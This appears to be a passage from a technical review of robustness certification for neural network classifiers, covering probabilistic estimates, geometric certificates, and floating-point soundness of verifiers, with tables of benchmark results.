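| Model 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| Model 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| Model 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
| Model 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| Model 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |
| ACAS Xu (five networks) | none | 0.82% to 2.79% | over 24 hours | 616 to 915 s |

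On the six synthetic networks in the table, RoMA was never off by more than one percentage point. Levy and Perl later reported a deviation of less than 1% and gave the ACAS Xu networks as their example of networks small enough for exact counting. But Exact Count didn't finish on any of the five ACAS Xu networks, so RoMA's results on them can't be compared with exact figures.

The agreement on the synthetic networks is weak evidence for the normal curve. These networks fail on 10% to 95% of draws, where plain counting works just as well. With 10,000 draws, counting has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. RoMA is supposed to outperform counting when the draws contain few or no failures, but the comparison includes no such case. RoMA's relative error in the failure rate is largest at the lowest exact rate, 10.60%, which it underestimates by about 9%.

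A better test could use a million plain draws, which would measure failure rates of 1% to 3% on ACAS Xu to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. For rates near one in a million, researchers could build small networks whose exact failure rate is known to be that low. Until someone does this, an estimate of 10^-9 from a few thousand draws is an extrapolation from the normal curve.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed often failed on text. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on labeling sentences as positive or negative. They made up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences by replacing words with others of similar meaning. The scores were normally distributed for 81.6% of sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other. For the remaining sentences, the tail of a normal curve doesn't reliably estimate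 the failure probability.

Then they simulated typing errors by replacing single letters. They tested 500 variants of each of 500 sentences, and the scores weren't normally distributed even after the Box-Cox transformation. RoMA's average robustness estimate for the better version was still 94.44%, close to the 94.61% they got by trying every replacement in all 1,821 sentences. Both figures are averages over sentences, so they could agree even if many individual estimates were wrong, some too high and others too low.

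Typing errors of this kind don't require an estimate. A sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 variants with one wrong letter, so a program can test them all and compute the exact failure probability for that sentence. If the probability is zero, this also proves that no single wrong letter changes the label.

### Changes that occur by accident

Real errors are seldom uniform within epsilon, though uniform changes are convenient to draw. A thermometer may be less accurate in hot weather, and a percentage can't go above 100. Scher and Trügler therefore give each input its own distribution of plausible changes, which someone who knows the application has to supply. This could be a normal distribution with correlated errors for continuous measurements, or a table of how often one answer appears in place of another for categories. Their "real-world robustness" is 1 minus the failure probability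 under this distribution, which they estimate by counting failures among random draws.

They argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example can't replace this probability. In one of their examples, a rule returns one label when two measurements both exceed their thresholds, and the other label otherwise. Suppose the measurement errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input 1 unit above the first threshold and far above the second fails about 16% of the time. An input 1 unit above both fails about 29% of the time, because either error can change the label. The nearest input with a different label is 1 unit away in both cases.

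Distance also doesn't account for which errors are likely. If a prediction changes when the temperature drops by 1 degree, it is practically safe with a sensor whose typical error is 0.1 degrees, but not with one whose typical error is 1 degree. Scher and Trügler consider fixing this by checking how probable the nearest adversarial example is. That would distinguish the two sensors but not the two thresholds, where the nearest examples are equally probable and the failure rates still differ.

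The argument is correct, but distance still limits the failure probability. If natural changes never exceed the robust radius, the failure probability is zero whatever their distribution. A certified radius can therefore make it unnecessary to model that distribution when the possible changes are small enough.

Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three classifiers, including a small random forest that distinguishes two kinds of iris flower and a neural network that classifies radar signals from the ionosphere using 32 measurements. They assumed normally distributed errors of various sizes and made 10,000 draws per input. The two measures ranked the inputs somewhat differently, and their agreement depended on the assumed error size. Adding correlations between the errors changed the scores noticeably for the irises but hardly at all for the radar signals.

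The third classifier, which was closer to a real application, predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. It uses ten weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a coarse grid. ERA5 represents its uncertainty with ten alternative versions of the weather at each time, and Scher and Trügler used the spread of these versions to model the errors separately for each prediction. Many predictions had a robustness of nearly 1. None was below 0.5, so no prediction was more likely to change than to stay the same, which the adversarial distances couldn't have shown.

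Even this error model is incomplete, because ten versions can vary in at most nine independent directions around their average. At least one combination of the ten variables therefore never changes in the model.

Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only for inputs with few values, because exploring a larger space would take too many draws, but that seems too pessimistic. Counting failures doesn't require exploring the space, since each draw either fails or doesn't. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the same for any number of input values, which is why smoothing can use it on large photographs. For photographs, the harder problem is specifying a realistic distribution of rain, blur and dirt.

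### Changing the model instead of the input

A prediction can also be fragile because the classifier learned from too little data or the wrong data. Robustness quantification keeps the input fixed and measures how wrong the model could be before the prediction changes. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) developed the idea for generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability for every combination of label and input values and predict the label with the highest joint probability for the given input.

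Suppose a share epsilon of the learned distribution is wrong and could be replaced by anything at all. (This epsilon measures error in the model and has nothing to do with the distance between inputs.) The robustness of the prediction is the smallest epsilon that can change the label. In the worst case, the whole replaced share falls on this exact input with the runner-up label. If p1 and p2 are the joint probabilities of the top two labels, they become equal when

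(1 - epsilon) × p1 = (1 - epsilon) × p2 + epsilon

so the robustness is d/(1 + d), where d = p1 - p2.

Suppose an insurer's form has two questions and half of all applicants are eligible. Each of one applicant's two answers has a probability of 0.8 among eligible people and 0.2 among the others. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies these probabilities because it treats the answers as independent once the label is known. It gives "eligible" a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and "not eligible" a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Its confidence in "eligible" is 0.32/0.34, or about 94%. The difference d is 0.30, so the robustness is about 0.23, which means the prediction holds as long as less than about 23% of the learned distribution is wrong.

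Detavernier and De Bock call this the global score. Their local score applies the same kind of error separately to each part of the model, here the share of eligible applicants and the probabilities of the answers. The altered model is therefore always another naive Bayes classifier. A short numerical search gives the local score, which is about 0.28 for this applicant.

Unlike confidence, the global score depends on how common the input is. If the same pair of answers were 100 times rarer under both labels, the confidence would still be 94%, but the score would drop to 0.003. Uncertainty scores estimate how doubtful a prediction is, for instance by retraining the classifier on resampled data and checking how much the versions disagree. Robustness scores instead measure how much error the prediction could withstand, without estimating how much there is. Detavernier and De Bock argue that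 this is an advantage when conditions have changed since training, because the training data then gives little indication of the size of the error.

### Do robust predictions turn out to be correct?

Researchers test these scores differently from input certificates. They rank the predictions by score, discard the lowest-ranked ones and check whether accuracy on the rest improves.

Detavernier and De Bock first did this with artificial data. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples, and in some runs mixed a random distribution into the training data, with a weight of up to 40%. As the data became scarcer or more distorted, the rankings by uncertainty worsened much more than the rankings by robustness. With 100 examples and no distortion, the two rankings were about equally good.

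Results on real data are more mixed. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared two kinds of robustness score with six uncertainty scores on 14 public datasets. The local robustness score gave the best ranking on 6 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests. When they trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples and corrupted 20% of the feature values, the local score gave the best ranking on 9.

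The global score did much worse. On a dataset of heart scans, its accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was 57%, compared with 95% for plain confidence. One likely reason is that each scan has 22 features, so joint probabilities vary enormously and the ranking mostly reflects how common each input is.

In the same study, Detavernier and De Bock combined robustness and uncertainty by taking a weighted average of the two rankings, with weights chosen on the training data. They report that the combination did best in most cases, but many of these are ties in which one ranking got all the weight. With naive Bayes, the combination beat both rankings on 8 of 14 datasets using the global score and on 4 using the local one. With generative forests, it beat both on only 1 dataset using the global score and 2 using the local one.

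Detavernier and De Bock later tested two other ways of measuring error in the model's parts on 11 datasets, in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026). They found small differences between the robustness scores and declined to name a best one. Confidence alone was a poor guide to accuracy for generative forests. Average accuracy was 83.8% for the most confident 90% of predictions, but only 81.4% for the most confident 10%. The most robust 10% were right about 90% of the time. An uncertainty score based on retrained classifiers did slightly better, at 91.7%, but robustness scores don't require retraining.

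### A version for any classifier that reports probabilities

Most neural networks don't learn joint probabilities and only report the probability of each label for the given input. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, Lassance and De Bock (2026) extended the idea to these classifiers by measuring model error through ratios of probabilities. If the top two labels have probabilities p1 and p2, an error must change their ratio by a factor of p1/p2 to make them equal. The score is (p1 - p2)/p1, which runs from 0 for a tie to 1 when the runner-up has zero probability.

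With two labels, this score ranks predictions exactly as confidence does, because p2 is always 1 - p1. With more labels, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give a score of 0.02, while 0.40 for one label and 0.10 for each of six others gives lower confidence but a score of 0.75. The score contains no information beyond the probabilities that the classifier reports, so it will also be high when a network is wrongly certain of its answer.

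Lassance and De Bock used the score on 15 datasets to decide which of two classifiers to trust for each input. On 11 of them, one of their two selection rules was more accurate than always using the classifier that had done best in validation. This rose to 12 when they corrupted 5% of the training and validation labels. Without corruption, all 11 gains were below 0.2 percentage points. The score also ranked predictions better than another robustness score did, but they did not compare its rankings with those from plain confidence.

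The score can also stay the same while robustness to input changes falls sharply. Converting the toy network's class scores to probabilities in the usual way makes p2/p1 equal to e^(-m), so the margin of 1.5 at x = 0 gives a score of about 0.78. If both hidden units counted ten times as much, the margin would become m = 1.5 - 10 × h1 - 10 × h2. The margin and score at x = 0 would stay the same, but the robust radius would drop from 1.5 to 0.15.

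## What a correct certificate does not say about the prediction

If a certificate is correct, including the arithmetic of the program that computed it, no change within the perturbation set can alter the prediction. We can rely on the prediction only if four other things are true, and the certificate doesn't prove any of them. The prediction must be right, and every input in the set must have the same true label. The set must also include the changes that will happen in use, and attackers must be unable to go outside it.

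### Stable and wrong

A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" has an infinite robust radius at every input, so a verifier can certify all its predictions at any epsilon. It is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of ten classes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and they use a noisy version of this example in which the classifier favours the same label with probability 0.75, whatever the input. Randomized smoothing with sigma = 0.5 would give every one of that classifier's predictions a radius of about 0.34.

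As the first section explained, only a constant classifier is robust at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, conclude from this that efforts to certify robustness are futile. In one of their examples, a classifier takes a single input and changes its label at about 0.6946. The nearest training example, at 0.7, is robust for any epsilon below 0.0054, but an input at the threshold isn't robust for any epsilon. Certificates for the training examples therefore don't show that other inputs are robust. But the certificate at 0.7 is still true, and Izza and Marques-Silva go too far in treating every verdict of local robustness as an error.

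Certified wrong labels are common in practice. Zargarbashi and colleagues report ImageNet results for a smoothed ResNet-50 in which one in five predictions certified at an L2 radius of 0.14 is wrong. The proportion falls as the radius grows, from 24% at a radius of zero to 10% at 0.75.

A large radius is thus some evidence that the label is right. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, similarly mention that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust. However, this pattern is observed in test data, not established by the proof, and may disappear on inputs unlike those in the test set.

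### When the true label changes inside the set

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to an input that alter its true label but not the model's prediction. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, in contrast to an ordinary adversarial example, where the prediction changes but the true label does not.

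MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). Researchers often use large L-infinity limits on these images, such as 0.3 or 0.4. A limit of 0.4 lets someone fade one stroke from 1 to 0.6 and add another at 0.4, which can be enough to turn a 3 into a 5. A classifier that first rounded every pixel to pure black or white would undo both changes, so it would be robust to them and would still read the digit as a 3.

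For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations. It used that match to guide how it changed the test digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels were for the same new digit.

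| L-infinity limit | Program succeeded | Person succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the original label was right for every image within the limit.

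Training for robustness made this problem worse. Of the images that the program made at a limit of 0.3 and that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. This comparison used only about 21 images, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a robust network can learn features that predict the label in the dataset but don't define it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and noise of size 0.4 doesn't affect it. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

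For photographs at 8/255, the assumption that the true label stays the same is safer, though not by as much as the distances between photographs suggest. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are about 54/255 apart, but the image halfway between them is within 27/255 of both, and at most one of their labels can be correct for it. Mangal and colleagues therefore require images of different classes to be at least 2 × epsilon apart. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of about 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. So changes two or three times the usual limit of 8/255 can alter the true label, even though the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are nearly seven times that limit apart.

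A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is unattainable. It would always place inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing it is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could label every new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. A second neural network could judge similarity instead, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both networks at once.

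### Harmless changes outside the set

Adding 0.1 to every pixel value makes a photograph slightly brighter, but a person would still recognise everything in it. The L-infinity distance from the original is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual limit. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the L2 distance is about 39. The certified radii for ImageNet in earlier sections were at most 3, so none of those certificates covers the brighter photograph.

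Increasing epsilon to 25.5/255 would bring the brighter photograph into the ball, but it would also bring in the images that people assign to another class, so we need a perturbation set with a different shape. For brightness and contrast, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) replaces each pixel value p with ψ × p + φ, using the same ψ and φ for the whole image. This set has only two dimensions, and it includes large changes in lighting but not arbitrary noise. It doesn't include a shadow across half the picture, because a shadow changes only some of the pixels.

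### Certifying rotations and camera movements

Rotations also form a small set, since every pixel value in the rotated picture depends only on the angle. The dependence isn't linear, so a verifier can't use it directly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a program called Super-DeepG that encloses the rotated pictures between linear bounds. (This is not the Cohen of the smoothing theorem.) It works as follows:

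1. Split the range of angles into pieces, for example of 1 degree each.
2. Within each piece, rotate the picture by a few sample angles. For every pixel, fit one straight line just below the sampled values and another just above them.
3. Bound how fast the pixel's value can change with the angle, and move the lines apart far enough to cover all the angles between the samples.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier such as CROWN, which bounds the network's margin.

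The third step makes the bounds sound by using a Lipschitz constant. The certificates described earlier also use one, but here it bounds the change in the picture instead of in the network's output.

Dividing the range of rotations into smaller pieces gives tighter lines. For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees in either direction, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 digits with pieces of 6 degrees and 98 with pieces of 1 degree. The network classified 98 of the unrotated digits correctly, so every correct prediction got a certificate. Each digit took 0.4 seconds, compared with 211 for the earlier program DeepG. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 photographs for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the network classified 74 correctly without rotation.

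Rotating a picture about its centre is easier to handle than moving the camera, which also changes the perspective. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certify predictions against camera movements for flat scenes, such as a traffic sign or a runway. When the scene is flat, a formula called a homography converts each point's position in the old view to its position in the new one. The pixel values again depend on only a few numbers, such as the camera's angle, so much the same procedure works.

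The table gives results from both papers. The networks differ, so the rows don't show precisely how much harder one change is than another.

| Change | Images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Picture rotated by up to 30° either way | MNIST | 98% |
| Picture rotated by up to 10° either way | CIFAR-10 | 65% |
| Picture rotated by up to 5° either way | TinyImageNet | 18% |
| Camera turned sideways by up to 1° | MNIST | 76% |
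| Camera turned sideways by up to 5° | MNIST | 25% |
| Camera turned sideways by up to 5° | CIFAR-10 | 7% |
| Camera moved by 10 cm | Runways | 16% |
| Camera rotated by 1° | Runways | 1% |

The runway classifier detects whether the runway is visible, which helps a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. Its certified movements are tiny for that job, since an airliner on approach travels 10 cm in less than two milliseconds. Its designers had not trained it for robustness, so such training might help. Durand and colleagues also tested traffic-sign recognition networks and could not certify any prediction against any of six camera movements, although 178 of those runs timed out without a verdict.

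These certificates depend on assumptions that a certificate for a pixel ball doesn't need. Super-DeepG assumes that each value in the rotated picture is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original, but a real camera held at an angle records new light with new noise. The certified set contains only rotations, so a rotated picture with a little sensor noise may be outside it. Larger rotations can also change the true label, as when a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

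When a camera turns, something new comes into view at the edge of the picture, and the certificate needs a rule for filling it in. Durand and colleagues filled the gap with either black or a mirror image of the picture, neither of which is what the camera would have recorded. For a sideways turn of up to 2.5 degrees, they certified 34% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the black fill and 42% with the mirror image.

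The scene has to be flat if the camera changes position, but not if it only turns on the spot, because changing position shifts nearby objects more than distant ones and can make them hide what is behind them. Durand and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen and that the lens distortion is known. They note that an earlier smoothing method for camera movements needs a three-dimensional map of the scene's points, which a system may not have for every photograph.

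Some changes, such as fog or the light at different times of day, have no simple formula. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes training a generative model on examples of changed inputs. The model takes an original image and a short list of numbers, called a code, and produces a changed version of the image. The perturbation set consists of all the versions the model can produce from codes within a certain distance of zero. The paper also defines measures of how well such a set fits the example changes.

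With a learned set, the certificate covers whatever the generative model can produce. If the training examples contained no low winter sun, the set may not contain it either, and nothing in the proof would show that it is missing. The size of the set is also hard to interpret because a distance between codes has no physical unit, whereas an engineer can compare a certified angle of 5 degrees with the play in a camera mount. Choosing realistic examples raises the same difficulty as choosing a realistic distribution of random changes, although a certificate doesn't require a probability for each change.

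### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, not on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest input with a different label may be the clean one.

The toy network returns A for x between -1.5 and 1.5, and B elsewhere. Suppose the clean input is 1.7, for which B is correct, and an attacker moves it to 1.0. The network now returns A, and a verifier will certify this wrong answer for any epsilon below 0.5. It would issue the same certificate for an untouched input of 1.0, so a certificate doesn't show whether the input was attacked.

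But a certificate can still rule out the possibility that an attack of limited size changed the label. Suppose we know that the attacker can move an input by at most 0.4. An input received at 1.0 must then have started between 0.6 and 1.4. The certificate proves that the label is A throughout that interval, so the clean input would have received the same label. Mangal and colleagues prove the general result: if the attacker's change is no larger than the radius certified at the received input, the clean input lies within that radius and has the same predicted label.

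A successful attack can therefore never produce an input with a certified radius larger than the attack itself. In the toy example, the attacker moved the input by 0.7 and the resulting radius was 0.5. Cullen and colleagues call it only a heuristic that attacked inputs tend to have smaller certificates than clean ones. That is fair as a comparison between the two groups, since a clean input can also lie close to a boundary, but the limit set by the size of the attack is exact. They accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's change is within the certified radius, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can know that the change is that small.

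This protection requires the system to certify the input it receives against the reverse of the changes an attacker can make. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that if an attacker can only insert words into a text, the system has to certify the received text against deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original. For L2 and L-infinity distance, the two directions are the same.

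If a system answers only when it can certify the prediction, an attacker can also try to make it refuse to answer. Suppose the system requires a radius of 0.4 and the clean input is 0.8. The toy network correctly returns A there, with a radius of 0.7. An attacker who moves the input to 1.2 reduces the radius to 0.3, so the system refuses to answer even though the label is still correct. When the required radius is epsilon, the clean input needs a radius of more than 2 × epsilon to guarantee an answer after any attack of size epsilon. Certified accuracy at epsilon, which researchers measure on clean test images, can therefore overstate how often such a system would answer correctly under attack.

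Even when the system answers, the certificate guarantees only that the attacker did not change the prediction. If the network would have misclassified the clean photograph, it gives the same wrong answer for the altered one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes or different kinds of change. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover that change, because the pixel's value changes by more than 8/255. Mangal and colleagues list attacks on physical objects, including eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224-by-224 photograph and changes each value there by half its range produces an L2 distance of about 19, and real attackers who can use one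 have little reason to stay within a radius of 1.

Attackers can also tamper with the training data so that the network learns to give an answer they chose whenever an input contains a hidden pattern. Such an input can still receive a valid certificate for that answer.

Cullen and colleagues worry that people will hear "certified" and drop other security measures, which would make certificates "security theater." They compare this with differential privacy, where critics have warned that companies could use formal guarantees as advertising. The concern is plausible, but they offer no study of how users understand robustness certificates. They accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, and they suggest using certificates as one of several sources of information when managing risk. They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because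 published certificates can help attackers.

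## Whether a certificate holds for the software that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers and prove facts about that function. The classifier in use is a program that approximates the function in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of significant digits. A certificate that is correct for the function can therefore be false for the program. The verifier is also a program, so its own rounding errors or bugs can make its results wrong.

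### Why the order of a sum matters

The 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 exactly but not 2^53 + 1, which rounds to 2^53. A program that computes 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 from left to right therefore gets 0. If it computes 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 instead, it gets 1, which is correct. In the 32-bit format, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, the same error occurs at 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

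A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum among many threads and then combines the partial results. The grouping depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Some programs combine partial results in whatever order the threads finish, so two runs on the same machine can differ. The file that describes the network usually doesn't specify the order either, because ONNX, a common exchange format, doesn't require a particular one.

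### Sound for the function, unsound for the program

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program could produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, but this doesn't guarantee practical soundness.

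Suppose the verifier computes 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 in that order. Nothing needs rounding, so its interval contains only 1. A program that computes 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 gets 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, 2^53 + 1 would have become the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and the final interval, from 0 to 2, would have contained both results.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation covers the program's result if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the program. But if the hardware may use any order, some sums will fall outside the bounds. Linear methods such as CROWN have the same weakness, because they reduce to interval propagation for a sum of constants. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, since the proof would still be about the real-number function. There is also no easy way to find the order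 that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest can miss it, and the team suspects that the search is NP-hard.

Tests on networks deliberately built to behave differently in different environments showed that none of these verifiers is practically sound: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

Rounding error seems to pose little danger to certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that does its own calculations exactly. On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, it found false certificates only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii people use for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3,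 a search among 8-bit images did not refute any test image's certificate. The certifier overestimates the Lipschitz constant, which usually leaves a margin far larger than the rounding error.

But the certifier never checks that the rounding errors are small. Murray altered the three networks to make these errors much larger, which lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, and 7.9% of the certificates for CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples. This is a greater concern for a buyer who relies on a supplier's certificates than for a developer certifying their own 32-bit network, who has little to worry about.

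### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Smoothing avoids part of the problem because it counts the actual program's outputs. The base classifier is allowed to be random, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate as long as the system in use runs the same program in the same way. The remaining problem comes from adding the noise.

The smoothing theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can differ between them. But in floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to 210/255 can produce some numbers that adding noise to 0 cannot, and vice versa. Voráček and Hein wrote a one-line classifier that detects this difference (*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, 2022). Smoothing certified its label at 210/255 within a radius of 1.26, but the smoothed label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

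The differences accumulate over the thousands of values in an image. For a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, there is another image within 2/255 such that fewer than one in a million noisy copies of the photograph could also be noisy copies of that image. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier that distinguishes two groups of the ten classes. It had a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, but each of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions during it.

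To fix this, they round the noisy image to steps of 1/255 and draw the rounded values directly as integers, which avoids floating-point addition. The radius in the one-line example then drops to 0.6, which is valid. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of images certified at each radius hardly changed, so the old certificates were probably fine in practice. The correction raises the time per image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds if every image reuses the same noise, and to 31.70 seconds if each gets fresh noise. The method is simplest for inputs that already lie on a grid, as 8-bit images do.

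### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-number function it is meant to analyse. The VNN-COMP 2026 competition counted "incorrect results (or missing CE)," where CE stands for counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report these counts for the regular track:

| Program | Count | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
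| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Digits under realistic distortions (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas (1) |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five programs, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The counts combine false proofs with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid, so they don't show how many false certificates each program issued. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexample files.

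A low count is also weak evidence of soundness, because a false proof is normally penalised only if another program finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, can report that a property holds after only sampling and optimisation, which its developer admits is unsound. It received credit for 204 such verdicts and only two penalties. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers on which no program had found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench*.

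Even counterexamples can be hard to judge when the margin is almost zero. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance. This enlarged the perturbation set, so one program could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could be right. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points but couldn't be used to penalise another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds too, so borderline verdicts are reproducible but still depend on the software.

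Benchmarks with known answers provide a better test. Of the competition's 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, 50 were constructed to have a counterexample and 50 to have none. SoundnessBench tests for false proofs on more ordinary networks. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points inside the perturbation sets while resisting the usual attacks everywhere else. The resulting 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

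*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) points out that any claimed proof on that year's SoundnessBench probably meant a bug, because every task had a counterexample. In the 2026 version, five programs each received credit for proofs on 14 of the 60 tasks, so a program can no longer do well by assuming that every property fails. The organisers are considering using known answers directly in the scoring.

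### Verifying the code directly

Software verifiers, which analyse ordinary computer programs, could in principle account exactly for rounding and the order of operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 short C programs with answers known or established in advance. Some of the programs check only one function, such as SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic SoftSign always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can fall, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

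On average, the tools were right 11% of the time, wrong 3% of the time and inconclusive otherwise. The 3% understates how unreliable they are, because 225 of their 1,018 definite verdicts, or 22%, were wrong. Of these, 215 were false alarms and ten were false assurances, all from one tool, PeSCo. The tools also scaled badly. The average tool correctly solved 42% of the tasks on single layers but only 3% of those on small control networks from the verification competition.

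Known answers helped developers. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a fault in ESBMC, one of the eight tools, and ESBMC's wrong verdicts on the current benchmark fell from 295 to zero in its next release. Manino and colleagues also took 208 properties with known counterexamples from the verification competition and translated them into C. For two of them, none of the recorded counterexamples worked after the translation.

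### What each remedy fixes, and what it costs

**Bounds that allow for rounding.** A verifier can require the margin to exceed a bound on the total rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, a classical bound that holds for every order of addition is about (n - 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2^-53 in the 64-bit format. For 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 this is about 4, so the result must lie between -3 and 5, which covers both 0 and 1. Allowing for rounding widens the interval, so the verifier issues fewer certificates.

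Murray applies this approach to Lipschitz certificates. His certifier adds a rounding allowance that holds throughout the perturbation set and accounts for rounding in its own calculations. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a 64-bit run of the network recover most of the lost ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding, loses most of its certificates on most of the same networks.

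The new method covers only fully connected networks with activations that need no rounding, such as ReLU, and assumes standard rounding. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified, so a bug could still produce a false one. For other methods, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) proposes interval arithmetic, but demonstrates it only on linear models and exact certificates.

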